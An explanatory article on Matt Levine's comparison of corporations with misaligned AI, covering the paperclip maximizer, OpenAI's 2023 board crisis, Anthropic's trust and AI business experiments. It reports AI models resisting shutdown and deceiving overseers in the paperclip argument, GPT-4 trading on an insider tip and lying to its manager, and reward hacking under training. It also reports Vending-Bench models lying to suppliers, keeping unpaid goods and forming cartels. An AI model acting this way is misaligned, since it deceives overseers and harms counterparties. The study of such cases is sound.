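# Matt Levine's comparison of corporations with misaligned AI

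## Levine, the corporation and the paperclip story

Matt Levine, a finance columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, has several times compared the way companies go wrong to misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. He has pointed out, usually as a joke, that a board of directors losing control of a clever chief executive, or employees hitting a target in a way that defeats its purpose, looks a lot like the problems AI researchers worry about.

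### Levine and Money Stuff

Before he wrote about finance, Levine was a mergers lawyer at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and then spent four years at Goldman Sachs, on a desk that sold companies complicated trades in their own stock. In 2011 he left for the Wall Street blog Dealbreaker, and Bloomberg hired him two years later. There he started Money Stuff, a newsletter that goes out every weekday afternoon and had 500,000 readers according to Harvard Magazine's *Matt Levine's Bloomberg Finance Column Makes Money Funny* (2025).

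That profile describes a typical column. Lawyers for a New Jersey mall with a water park, two ski lifts and about five million visitors a year were arguing that the mall was not in operation. Levine turned the argument into an imaginary conversation in which a company admits to its investors that it is selling widgets and making money, but tells them that, under the fine print, they get nothing until it is in "full commercial operation". The joke also explains the dispute, in which the investors' right to payment depends on a defined term that the company has every reason to read as narrowly as it can.

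Levine told Olunkwa (2026), in the interview *Matt Levine*, that he tends to "experience the structure first" and is less interested in clashes of personality. He told Harvard Magazine that he will never know the most details, but that he can offer specialists a new way of looking at what they already know. A daily newsletter lets him raise an idea without settling it, so his comparison with AI is a string of remarks made over years, with no worked-out theory behind them. He has not dropped the subject. The topics listed for an October 2026 episode of Levine and Greifeld's *Money Stuff*, the podcast that accompanies the newsletter, included "potential securities-fraud liability for destroying humanity".

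### Who controls a company

In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, the board hires and can fire the chief executive, and the chief executive manages everyone else. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), the board usually aims to maximize value for the shareholders, who can enforce that aim with votes and lawsuits. Shareholder value is the worth of the company to its owners, usually measured by the share price. In *Shareholder Value Could Be Worse*, Levine (2018) associates the economists Milton Friedman, Michael Jensen and William Meckling with the strict version of this view, in which managers' only duty is to earn shareholders as much as they can within the law.

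Economists describe every link in this chain as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it on the principal's behalf and may have other aims. Agency costs are what principals lose because agents follow their own aims, plus what principals spend on watching them. Suppose a chief executive who owns 1% of a company spends $10 million of its money on a jet that does nothing for the business. The chief executive bears $100,000 of the cost and the other shareholders bear $9.9 million, so any chief executive who values the jet at more than $100,000 gains from buying it. The shareholders could pay someone to catch such spending, but that person's pay is also an agency cost.

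Charities have the problem too. In *OpenAI: Nonprofit Governance*, a Bloomberg column of November 21, Levine (2023) imagines a charity for the homeless deciding whether to spend its next dollar on food or staff salaries. The staff might prefer the salaries, and the board has to manage that conflict.

A person with a few hundred shares in a huge company has almost no influence on the election of directors and little reason to study the candidates. Much of the voting has passed to fund managers, who are agents themselves. Levine (2018), in *The Crisis Was in the System*, discusses a paper by the Harvard law professor John Coates, who expected that roughly twelve people at large investment institutions would soon have practical power over most public companies in the United States. Most directors work part-time and depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about the company. The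 chief executive cannot watch thousands of employees and has to manage them by numbers. Lawsuits are a limited check because, under the business judgment rule, American courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest.

In *AI Builds Some Pyramids*, Levine (2026) observes that the founders of AI companies are especially keen to keep control away from outside investors and boards. All technology founders like control, he writes, but AI founders also believe they are making something uniquely dangerous that must not fall into the wrong hands.

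### The paperclip maximizer

The other half of the comparison is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone gives a very capable AI a single objective, to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI is a maximizer, meaning it chooses whatever action yields the most of one measured quantity. Everything else, including human life, affects its choices only if it changes the number of paperclips.

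At first the AI behaves like a good factory manager, cutting waste and finding cheaper wire. But no number of paperclips is enough, because one more always counts as an improvement. Steel, energy, money and computing power can all be used to make more paperclips, so the AI keeps acquiring them long after any human manager would have stopped. In the version in *OpenAI Was Never Going to Save Us From the Robot Apocalypse* (2023), new mines and steel plants keep opening while unwanted paperclips lie a foot deep along the sidewalks. When the world's iron runs out, the AI turns to the traces of iron in human blood.

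Resistance to shutdown follows from the same arithmetic. Say the AI expects to make *N* paperclips if it keeps running and a smaller number, *n*, if someone switches it off, and let *p* be the probability that someone does. The expected number of paperclips is

*pn* + (1 − *p*)*N* = *N* − *p*(*N* − *n*),

which goes up as *p* goes down. Disabling the switch lowers *p*. So does deceiving the person who stands next to it, or running a copy somewhere else. A maximizer takes any such step that gains more paperclips than it costs, and it does so without any fear of death.

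Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, stresses that the AI need not hate humanity or consciously seek power. The community site LessWrong says in its entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* that even an AI that competent people designed without malice could end up destroying humanity. The "squiggle" in the entry's new name is a tiny paperclip-shaped molecule, which people would consider almost worthless. In the familiar telling, the AI carries out a foolish order too well. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also mentions the possibility that an AI develops unexpected goals of its own. In that case, a more careful order would not have helped.

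The paperclip story is an argument about what would follow if someone built such a machine, and some of its steps have better support than others. *The goblins are the paperclips* (2026) starts from a fault in OpenAI's models, which had begun putting metaphors about goblins and other creatures into unrelated answers. The essay treats the fault as real evidence for the mechanism that the paperclip argument relies on, in which a system under pressure to maximize something finds a shortcut that nobody intended. It also concedes that this mechanism is more modest than the conclusions people draw from it. That seems right, because OpenAI dealt with the goblins by adding an instruction to the prompt, and a model that stops when told to is poor evidence that AI would resist being shut down.

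*AI and the paperclip problem* (2018), a column on the policy site VoxEU, makes an economic objection to the later steps. It argues that a paperclip AI could not seize power without creating a second AI that specialized in acquiring power. The second AI would then have power over the first as well as over people, so the first would face an agency problem of its own and hold back. The objection does not apply to an AI that could gather power with its own abilities, because it would not need to create a second one.

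### The two side by side

| | The paperclip story | An ordinary company |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The makers, in one instruction | Shareholders and the law in outline; directors and managers in detail |
| Who pursues it | The AI | The chief executive and the staff |
| Who watches | The makers | Directors, and shareholders behind them |
| Who can stop it | Whoever holds the off switch, for as long as the switch works | Directors, by firing the chief executive; shareholders, by replacing directors; courts, in narrow cases |

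In both columns, someone delegates a job to a more capable or better-informed agent and keeps a veto in case things go badly. The veto is useful only if it still works when the agent has a reason to get around it.

However, the agents differ in a way the table does not show. Agency costs arise because a manager has aims besides the principal's, such as the jet. The paperclip AI in its familiar form has no other aims, and causes trouble by following its instruction to the letter. A standard remedy for a disloyal manager is to tie the manager's pay closely to some measure of what the owners want, such as the share price. If the measure is a bad one, this remedy makes the manager more like the paperclip AI.

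### Three different claims

"Companies are like misaligned AI" can mean at least three things, and they need separate evidence.

The comparison can mean that a chief executive is like an AI and the board is like its makers. Levine applied it to Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board fired in November 2023. In this version, the overseers fear someone who can outmaneuver them and whose next move they cannot predict, even if he has done no harm yet and nobody has set him a bad target.

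The comparison can also mean that employees with targets are like an AI. Levine (2023), in *The Robots Will Insider Trade*, a Bloomberg column of November 29 that also contains the Altman joke, compares bank employees who are under pressure to make money with an AI that traded on inside information in a laboratory test. The same column discusses Wells Fargo, whose bankers met their sales goals by opening accounts that customers had not requested. The overseers in this case have plenty of power, since a bank can dismiss a banker whenever it likes. The problem is the proxy measure, a quantity that is easy to count and that the employer rewards in place of the real goal.

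The comparison can also mean that the company itself is the AI and shareholder value is its paperclip. On this view, the company would do damage even if every executive were obedient and every target well chosen, because its goal leaves out most of what people care about. The science-fiction writers Charlie Stross and Ted Chiang, among others, made this claim before Levine wrote about it. *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly, 2023) takes up Stross's phrase "slow AIs", and Scott Alexander criticized Chiang's essay in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018).

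Levine is much more skeptical of comparing a whole company to misaligned AI than his jokes about executives might suggest. In *Shareholder Value Could Be Worse*, he notes that critics compare profit-maximizing companies to "science-fiction robot villains" and answers that this "probably overstates matters". He came closer to the idea two weeks earlier, in *The Crisis Was in the System*, where he wrote that Facebook had moved beyond the "conscious control" of the people who built it. But that remark describes a system with effects nobody intended, and such a system need not be maximizing anything.

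The claims can even count against one another. The unwanted accounts at Wells Fargo mostly earned the bank nothing, as Levine points out, and they got it into a lot of trouble. They are good evidence that employees game their targets, but for the same reason they are evidence that the bank was not much of a maximizer of shareholder value. A chief executive who escapes the board's control to pursue private aims raises the same difficulty, because the more freely such people act, the less the company resembles a single machine with a single goal. The remedies also differ. A stronger board might restrain a chief executive, and a better measure might fix a sales program, but if the fault lay in shareholder value as a goal, neither would help, and a stronger board might just pursue that goal harder.

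### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and the company at the center of Levine's best-known examples, had an unusual chain of control. A charity, OpenAI Inc., was at the top. Its mission was to build safe artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) for the benefit of humanity, and three of its six board members, including Altman, worked at OpenAI. The charity controlled OpenAI Global LLC, an $86 billion business whose owners included Microsoft, venture capital firms and employees. These investors had no representatives on the board and could not vote to remove it. Their returns were capped at a set limit, up to one hundred times the investment, and the rest went to the nonprofit. Levine wrote that the staff answered to the board and the board answered to no one, except perhaps the directors' own consciences. He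 later told Olunkwa that this kind of arrangement "almost guarantees internal friction". In October 2025 OpenAI made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of it and can still appoint and remove every director, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

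## The chief executive as the AI its overseers cannot control

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman during a video call. The only reason they gave in public was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with them. According to Read's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, quit that day and three senior researchers followed him. By Sunday night the board had appointed its second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Early on Monday Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. By that afternoon about 90% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter telling the board to resign and bring Altman back. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to fire him. On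 Wednesday, five days after the firing, OpenAI announced Altman's return. Of the four directors, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat on the board.

### What the board was entitled to do

Levine wrote about the crisis as it unfolded. In an early passage, which appears in The Tynan Files' *The future of AI is the revenge of Clippy*, he guessed at the board's motive. He wrote that the directors apparently felt Altman was commercializing products too aggressively and worried that this made OpenAI more likely to create a rogue AI that would "murder or enslave humanity".

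He also imagined the board using its full legal powers, in a hypothetical that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on November 20. In it, OpenAI's board and its new chief executive pay the investors their capped return, say goodbye and go back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity. The investors wail, but "that is what they agreed to", and they have no legal recourse. A well-governed superintelligence then solves all of humanity's problems, nobody needs Microsoft products, and capitalism ends.

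Levine described the legal position correctly. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), everyone who invested in OpenAI's for-profit partnership signed an agreement accepting the cap and the nonprofit board's control. The subsidiary in which Microsoft held its stake advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Under a clause reproduced in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and OpenAI might never make one.

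### A mission with a condition attached

The staff letter accused the board of telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Levine answered "Yes!" in his column the next day, *OpenAI: Nonprofit Governance*. He read the mission as an instruction to build artificial general intelligence if it is safe and, if it turns out not to be, to "delete the code and burn down the building". The directors might have had their facts wrong, but an organization with such a mission needs somebody who is willing to destroy its work.

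Levine argued that OpenAI's staff could not be the ones to destroy its work, because they were there to do that work and would be too conflicted. Many also owned shares they would soon be able to sell. Hiring made the conflict worse, because OpenAI needed talented and driven people to be first to build artificial general intelligence, and such people would probably be more enthusiastic about AI than the mission called for. If it had hired people who were very nervous about AI, they probably would not have been first. The remaining option was to hire the enthusiasts and have a board watch them.

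None of this persuaded Levine that the board was right to fire Altman. He called the directors "outside kibbitzers" and said he would probably bet on the staff, who knew what they were talking about even if they also liked building AI. He added that destroying OpenAI was unlikely to prevent a rogue AI, because competitors would happily hire all its employees.

His bet shows a difficulty with any veto of this kind. The board is useful only if it will sometimes overrule people who know more than it does, but those people will often be right, and part-time directors have few ways of telling when they are wrong. The makers of a very capable AI would face a similar difficulty if it objected to being switched off and gave reasons they could not assess.

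### Altman as the AI

Levine made the comparison with AI explicit on November 29, in *The Robots Will Insider Trade*. Responding to the journalist Ezra Klein's account of the board's motives, Levine called the firing "a metaphorical fight about AI safety". He imagined the directors thinking that Altman was smarter than they were and could outmaneuver them. In this account, he had done nothing wrong so far, but they didn't understand how his mind worked and couldn't be sure what he would do as his capabilities grew, so they had to shut him down before he became too powerful. "That is exactly the AI misalignment worry!" Levine wrote. He apologized for repeating an old joke, said that events kept making it more pointed, and suggested that Altman might turn the old directors into paper clips.

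The directors in this joke act before they have evidence of wrongdoing, and that can be reasonable. If they wait, they learn more about whether Altman is dangerous, but he also becomes harder to remove. Suppose there is a probability *q* that he is dangerous and would do harm *H*, and that trying to fire a harmless chief executive costs *C*. Firing him now works with probability *s*. If the directors wait until they know the truth, firing him works only with a lower probability, *r*. Acting now is better when

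*q*(*s* − *r*)*H* > (1 − *q*)*C*.

The faster Altman is escaping the board's control, the larger the gap between *s* and *r*, and the less suspicion the board needs to justify acting early. People who worry about AI make the same argument for stopping a system before it has done anything terrible. But the argument also needs *s* to be reasonably high. If the board could no longer remove Altman in practice, firing him early gained it very little and still did a great deal of damage.

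Among the other parts of the crisis, the overseers match the AI story most closely. A small group of directors had the power to stop work that most of them could not have done themselves. Altman had described this power as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023 that it was important for the board to be able to fire him. The suspected deception also fits. The directors complained that Altman's lack of candor made their job harder, and an AI that misled its testers would cause the same trouble, since the testers depend partly on what it tells them.

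The shutdown worked at first, and Altman lost his job on the Friday. People outside the boardroom then helped him undo it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, other investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital campaigned for his return, and the staff threatened to leave. Altman needed other people to want him back, unlike the paperclip AI, which disables its own off switch. The closest equivalent for an AI would be a system that so many customers and employees relied on that its makers could not realistically turn it off, whether or not it resisted.

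The attempt also left the overseers weaker than before, as Harvard law professor Jesse Fried points out in an interview with Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Fried says the directors thought they could not trust Altman to lead a safe OpenAI, and the result was that Altman stayed while they and several safety-minded researchers left.

### A veto without a board seat

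*OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 2023) relayed reports at the end of November that OpenAI's enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft, Thrive or other investors. Levine thought the investors had gained a good deal even without formal power. The old board had been unpredictable to them because it might fire Altman. The new directors would know that if they leaned too far towards the nonprofit's mission, the company could "vanish in a puff of smoke". In his view, the events of November suggested that the investors already had a practical veto over the board's most important choices and so did not need a seat.

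The investors never have to vote to use this veto, because the directors avoid decisions that they can foresee would drive away the staff and the money. The veto covers only decisions large enough to provoke a walkout, and it is more accurate to say that investors and employees held it together. Microsoft could not have put much pressure on the board by hiring Altman alone. Its offer mattered because hundreds of employees were ready to follow him, and they could threaten to leave partly because Microsoft was willing to hire them.

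Their interests also overlapped. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Loui points out that OpenAI had moved its early nonprofit employees into the for-profit company, where they all had a financial interest. That left few people to stand up for the nonprofit. The hosts of Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* podcast conclude that the board was "toothless".

That is a little too strong. A threat to destroy the company has no force against directors who are prepared to see it destroyed, and these directors had said that its destruction could be consistent with their mission. Levine's remark about competitors suggests why they might have given in anyway. If the staff would have built the same AI at Microsoft, an empty OpenAI would have made nobody safer. The board's retreat therefore shows that control over one company is worth much less when its people can carry on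 the work at another, but it does not prove that the board cared more about the business than about safety.

### How far the comparison holds

Altman's power was human, and the board had ordinary ways of dealing with it. Directors can question a chief executive and check the answers against what other people tell them. They can appoint a replacement, as OpenAI's board did twice in three days. A chief executive also has to worry about lawsuits and sworn testimony. These checks work on Altman because he is a single person with a reputation and money to lose. The off-switch argument about AI concerns a system that might copy itself or evade questioning far better than any person could.

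The staff are an even bigger problem for the comparison. In most stories about a dangerous AI, the people who help it have been tricked or do not understand what they are helping. OpenAI's employees knew Altman and the technology, and made up their own minds. Their shares gave them a selfish reason to want him back, but Levine still thought they were probably right. If they were, the board's defeat corrected a mistake. That could not happen in the paperclip story, because its AI has a goal that is bad for everyone. The events at OpenAI are therefore good evidence that a formal power to shut something down can fail when it is needed, but not that Altman was dangerous.

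### Candor and safety

Levine's version depends on the directors having nothing against Altman except his growing power. Later accounts suggest that they had a more common complaint, that he was dishonest. In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) draws on reporting by The Information to recount Sutskever's testimony about a memo alleging that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost in May 2026, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review also found a breakdown in trust.

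Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Shear said during the crisis that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". But he had played no part in the decision, and within two days was reportedly threatening to leave unless the board explained its reasoning in writing. Sutskever wrote within days of the firing that he deeply regretted his part in it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and is a firm critic of Altman, calls the review "mostly fake" in *OpenAI #16*, on the grounds that it concentrated on possible crimes and never produced a public report. In *OpenAI #12* he concludes that Altman tried to force out a director by lying to directors about what other directors had said.

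Candor and safety were hard to separate. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes part of a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, gives an example from the winter of 2022. Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, an outside director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. In an account of the crisis excerpted on Slashdot, people familiar with Sutskever's thinking say he believed Altman's behavior was ruining any chance of sound decisions about safety. The directors may have had no disagreement with Altman about a particular product and still have thought they could not oversee safety if he misinformed them.

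If these accounts are right, Levine's joke gets an important detail wrong. It describes a man who had "done nothing wrong so far", but the directors believed he had already deceived them. The comparison with AI still holds, but it now concerns an agent that gives its overseers false information, which worries AI researchers as much as growing power does. It is also less striking, because boards have always had to deal with executives who mislead them, and the reason for firing them is clear without an analogy with AI. The board found out what it needed to know about the approvals through ordinary checking by Toner. Its trouble came later, when it could not persuade the staff.

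### Control of OpenAI since the crisis

Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that investors balked at leaving the nonprofit in control after the firing. In 2024 OpenAI began planning to remove that control, but it had dropped the plan by May 6, 2025, when Levine published *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*. The October 2025 restructuring left the OpenAI Foundation in control, and the Foundation's safety and security committee can veto safety-related decisions.

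Fried told Gioino that these guardians are not "really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He does not expect them to do anything drastic soon, because Altman selected the current board and nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board. He worries about their successors. The same facts will alarm people with the opposite fear, that there is too little oversight, because the Foundation's veto is unlikely to be much of a check on the company if mostly the same people sit on both boards. Fried also thinks that if the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to sell shares to the public at a good price, the company may ask the state attorneys general to change the agreement.

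Fried and Idan Reiter have written a paper comparing OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company's Israeli licensee. After boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states, Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territory it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses. As at OpenAI, the directors had strong legal rights but ended up further from their goal after using them.

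### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the maker of Claude, went public on November 19, 2026, almost exactly three years after Altman's firing. It is also a public benefit corporation with its own oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, the trust generally elects and can remove a majority of the directors.

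Fried prefers this arrangement to OpenAI's because it has what he calls a kill switch. He told Gioino in June 2026 that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. He expects the trustees, knowing this, to back off from anything the investors really disliked. This resembles Levine's practical veto, but Anthropic's investors had it as a legal right. The kill switch protects the company from reckless trustees, but it also means that the trust might give way in the case it exists for, when safety would cost investors a lot of money. Whether it is an improvement depends on which of these failures seems more likely.

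The terms of the kill switch are hard to examine because they are presumably in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. The LessWrong user loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, went through the company's certificate of incorporation in October and found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. The same post shows that the trust's majority on the board was fragile before the share sale. The trust had four of the seven seats, but one was vacant, which left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was entitled to break a tie.

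Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic created a new share structure for its public offering, with five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale. A single share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Other employees receive a class of stock that lets them vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from his reading of the filing that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

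In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated the board, although they had no legal right to overrule it. If Mowshowitz is correct, Anthropic has already given its own chief executive and staff that right. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, the overseers would then also lose, but more quickly and with less disorder.

The trustees' expertise also matters. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, listed the trustees in mid-2026 as Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. He judged the trust well placed to think about foreign policy and economic disruption, but less so about losing control of AI. Mowshowitz likewise thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. Such trustees could probably spot a chief executive who was misleading them. They would find it harder to judge whether a new model was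 safe to release, and would have to rely on the company's staff for much of the answer.

### Founders who cannot be fired

Levine returned to the subject of control on June 16, 2026, in *AI Builds Some Pyramids*, a column about AI founders who want to keep their technology out of the wrong hands. Levine jokes that the wrong hands belong to BlackRock, the giant fund manager. He quotes Musk, who did not "feel comfortable building a robot army" if he could then be ousted because of recommendations from ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote.

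This reverses the 2023 joke, in which the chief executive was the danger and the board's power to fire him was the safeguard. A founder who thinks like Musk sees the technology as the danger, and believes a board that can fire him makes it worse, because his replacement might use the robots badly. Both arguments assume that AI is too powerful to be left to the wrong people, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether anyone should be able to remove the person in charge. Anthropic has tried to accommodate both by giving an outside trust most of the board seats and the company's founders most of the votes on everything else.

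## Employees and AI systems that meet the target and miss the goal

In the November 2023 column that likens Altman to an AI, Levine also sorts bank scandals by what the employees were up to.

Many of Levine's stories begin with a bank that gives its employees incentives to make money and puts them under pressure to do it. Making money is hard, and usually some employees respond by taking risks that endanger the bank or by cheating its customers. Less often, employees just pretend to have made money. A trader reports a profit that does not exist or overvalues a portfolio, and the bosses believe it.

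Levine distinguishes a type of scandal in which a bank rewards staff for a proxy measure that tends to go with making money, such as the number of products its customers hold. Staff under pressure may find what he calls "easy, degenerate ways" to raise that number without making the bank any money.

### Accounts, interviews and mortgage forms

His main example is Wells Fargo. The bank expected customers with several of its products to be more loyal and bring in more revenue, so it rewarded bankers for selling extra products. Signing customers up without asking was easier than persuading them to buy. In 2016 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB 2016) fined the bank $100 million, and two other authorities took a further $85 million. By the bank's own analysis, employees had opened more than two million deposit and credit card accounts that customers might not have authorized.

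Very little of this made money. Mortgage Daily counts 1.5 million deposit accounts, about 85,000 of which incurred roughly $2 million in fees, and 565,443 credit card applications, about 14,000 of which led to $403,145 in charges. That averages a little over a dollar per suspect account. The fines were more than 75 times the combined fees and charges.

Rewarding employees only for accounts with money in them might not have helped. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2016) describes employees moving money from customers' other accounts into the new deposit accounts, so many of the fakes would still have qualified.

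Levine's next case also comes from Wells Fargo, which wanted a more diverse staff and told managers to interview a woman or a person of color for open positions. He cites reporting by Emily Flitter of the New York Times that employees satisfied the rule by holding such interviews for jobs they had already decided to give to someone else.

The last example concerns mortgages. American law asks banks to record applicants' race and gender so that the government can spot a lender that rejects every Black applicant. Applicants may decline to answer. The CFPB had just brought a case over mortgage staff who recorded that applicants had declined instead of asking them, because it was easier. Some applicants really do decline, so a single false form looks normal and the problem is visible only in the totals. Levine remarks that someone will eventually notice a lender whose applicants all decline.

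### A banker's day

Some invented numbers show how far a measure and its purpose can separate. Suppose a real sale takes a banker two hours and earns the bank $100, while a fake account takes five minutes and earns nothing. An eight-hour day can then go in any of these ways:

| Real sales | Fake accounts | Accounts reported | Earned for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | $400 |
| 3 | 24 | 27 | $300 |
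| 2 | 48 | 50 | $200 |
| 1 | 72 | 73 | $100 |
| 0 | 96 | 96 | $0 |

As long as bankers are honest, accounts and earnings rise together, which is presumably why a bank would count accounts. An honest banker can open at most four. To report more, a banker has to cheat, and each real sale given up to do so costs the bank $100 and adds 23 accounts to the report. A manager who sees only the report will think the worst banker is 24 times as good as the best one. A measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart.

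Training can also teach an AI to meet the target and miss the goal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more common. Because the adjustment depends only on the score, training reinforces a method that scores well but defeats the purpose of the task, just as it would an honest one.

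An AI in the banker's job might start out faking accounts on one day in a hundred and working honestly on the rest. In a simplified model of training, each round makes each way of working more or less common in proportion to its score. Faking scores 96 and honest work scores 4, so the odds of faking grow 24-fold every round. Over three rounds, the share of days spent faking goes from 1%, too rare for anyone to notice, to about 20%, then 85%, then more than 99%.

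Bankers who open fake accounts know what they are doing, and some bankers will refuse to. The training procedure has no equivalent of that refusal unless the developers build it into the score or the model already has a strong tendency not to cheat. But developers can retrain a model or test thousands of copies of it, which a bank can't do with its staff.

### The AI that traded on a tip

The AI in Levine's column came from a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, work as a trader in a simulated market, under pressure to perform. The model received an illicit tip about a company's merger and bought shares in that company. It then reasoned privately about what to tell its manager, and lied. Levine was delighted that researchers testing whether an AI would deceive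 its makers to do evil had chosen insider trading. He could see why, since a trading game with a tempting tip is much easier to build safely than a simulated murder.

Levine called the result "a very human form of AI misalignment" and pointed out that not everyone at SAC Capital, a hedge fund, had resisted this sort of pressure either. But he likens this AI to bank employees who are told to make money and are struggling to do so, not to the staff who opened fake accounts.

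The simulated firm's insider trade seems to be a case of pursuing an acceptable goal by forbidden means. The firm wanted profits, and trading on a merger tip is a good way to make them. If we say that the firm really wanted *lawful* profits, and that profit was only a proxy for its goal, then every broken rule becomes a failure of measurement and the idea of a proxy no longer picks out a particular kind of failure. A more useful test is whether the employer would be pleased with the result if it never learned how the employee got it. A firm might gladly keep the insider's profits, whereas Wells Fargo got almost nothing from most of its fake accounts.

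The distinction affects what an overseer should do. Wells Fargo could have chosen a better measure than the number of accounts, but a better measure of profit would not have stopped the insider trade, because the profits were real. The firm has to watch how its traders make their money, and the model's lie made that harder.

The experiment is also weak evidence about training, because the researchers put a finished model in a stressful situation rather than rewarding it for trading profits over many rounds and observing what it learned. The experiment did show, in 2023, that a model could break a rule and hide that it had done so without anyone telling it to.

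### A shopkeeper that was too obliging

Later experiments have given AIs a business to run. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic told its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 to make a profit from a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, restocked the shop and played the wholesaler. The model, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop for about a month and lost money.

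Claudius lost much of the money by being nice to customers. According to Anthropic, employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, and it sold them tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It offered Anthropic staff 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius agreed and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, replying that it would keep the request in mind.

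Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too likely to grant requests. If so, the written goal was clear but influenced the model less than a tendency from its training, much as a salesperson hired from a charity might keep giving things away. The paperclip maximizer, by contrast, would have sold the soft drinks because doing so served its goal.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared. Anthropic also appointed an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set targets such as selling 100 items in a week and to forbid prices below a 50% margin. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often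 as it refused them. Some of the generosity had moved from prices to refunds and credits, which gave up the revenue entirely and were not covered by the margin rule.

Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of Cash, its chief executive. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, the shopkeeper, so it had many of the same blind spots. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer worked better than pressure from Cash.

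Claudius and Cash also came close to breaking the law, though not under pressure. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Cash cancelled the plan and apologized. Unlike GPT-4, which had hidden its insider trade from its manager, these agents seem not to have known the rule.

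### Lying to suppliers

The obliging shopkeeper was an early model, and more recent ones bargain harder. Andon Labs tests them in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. In the first version, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), every model had runs that failed because it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The instructions state that the model will be "judged solely" on its final bank balance.

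Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports the models' earnings and conduct. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made up the number.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
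| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against other models |
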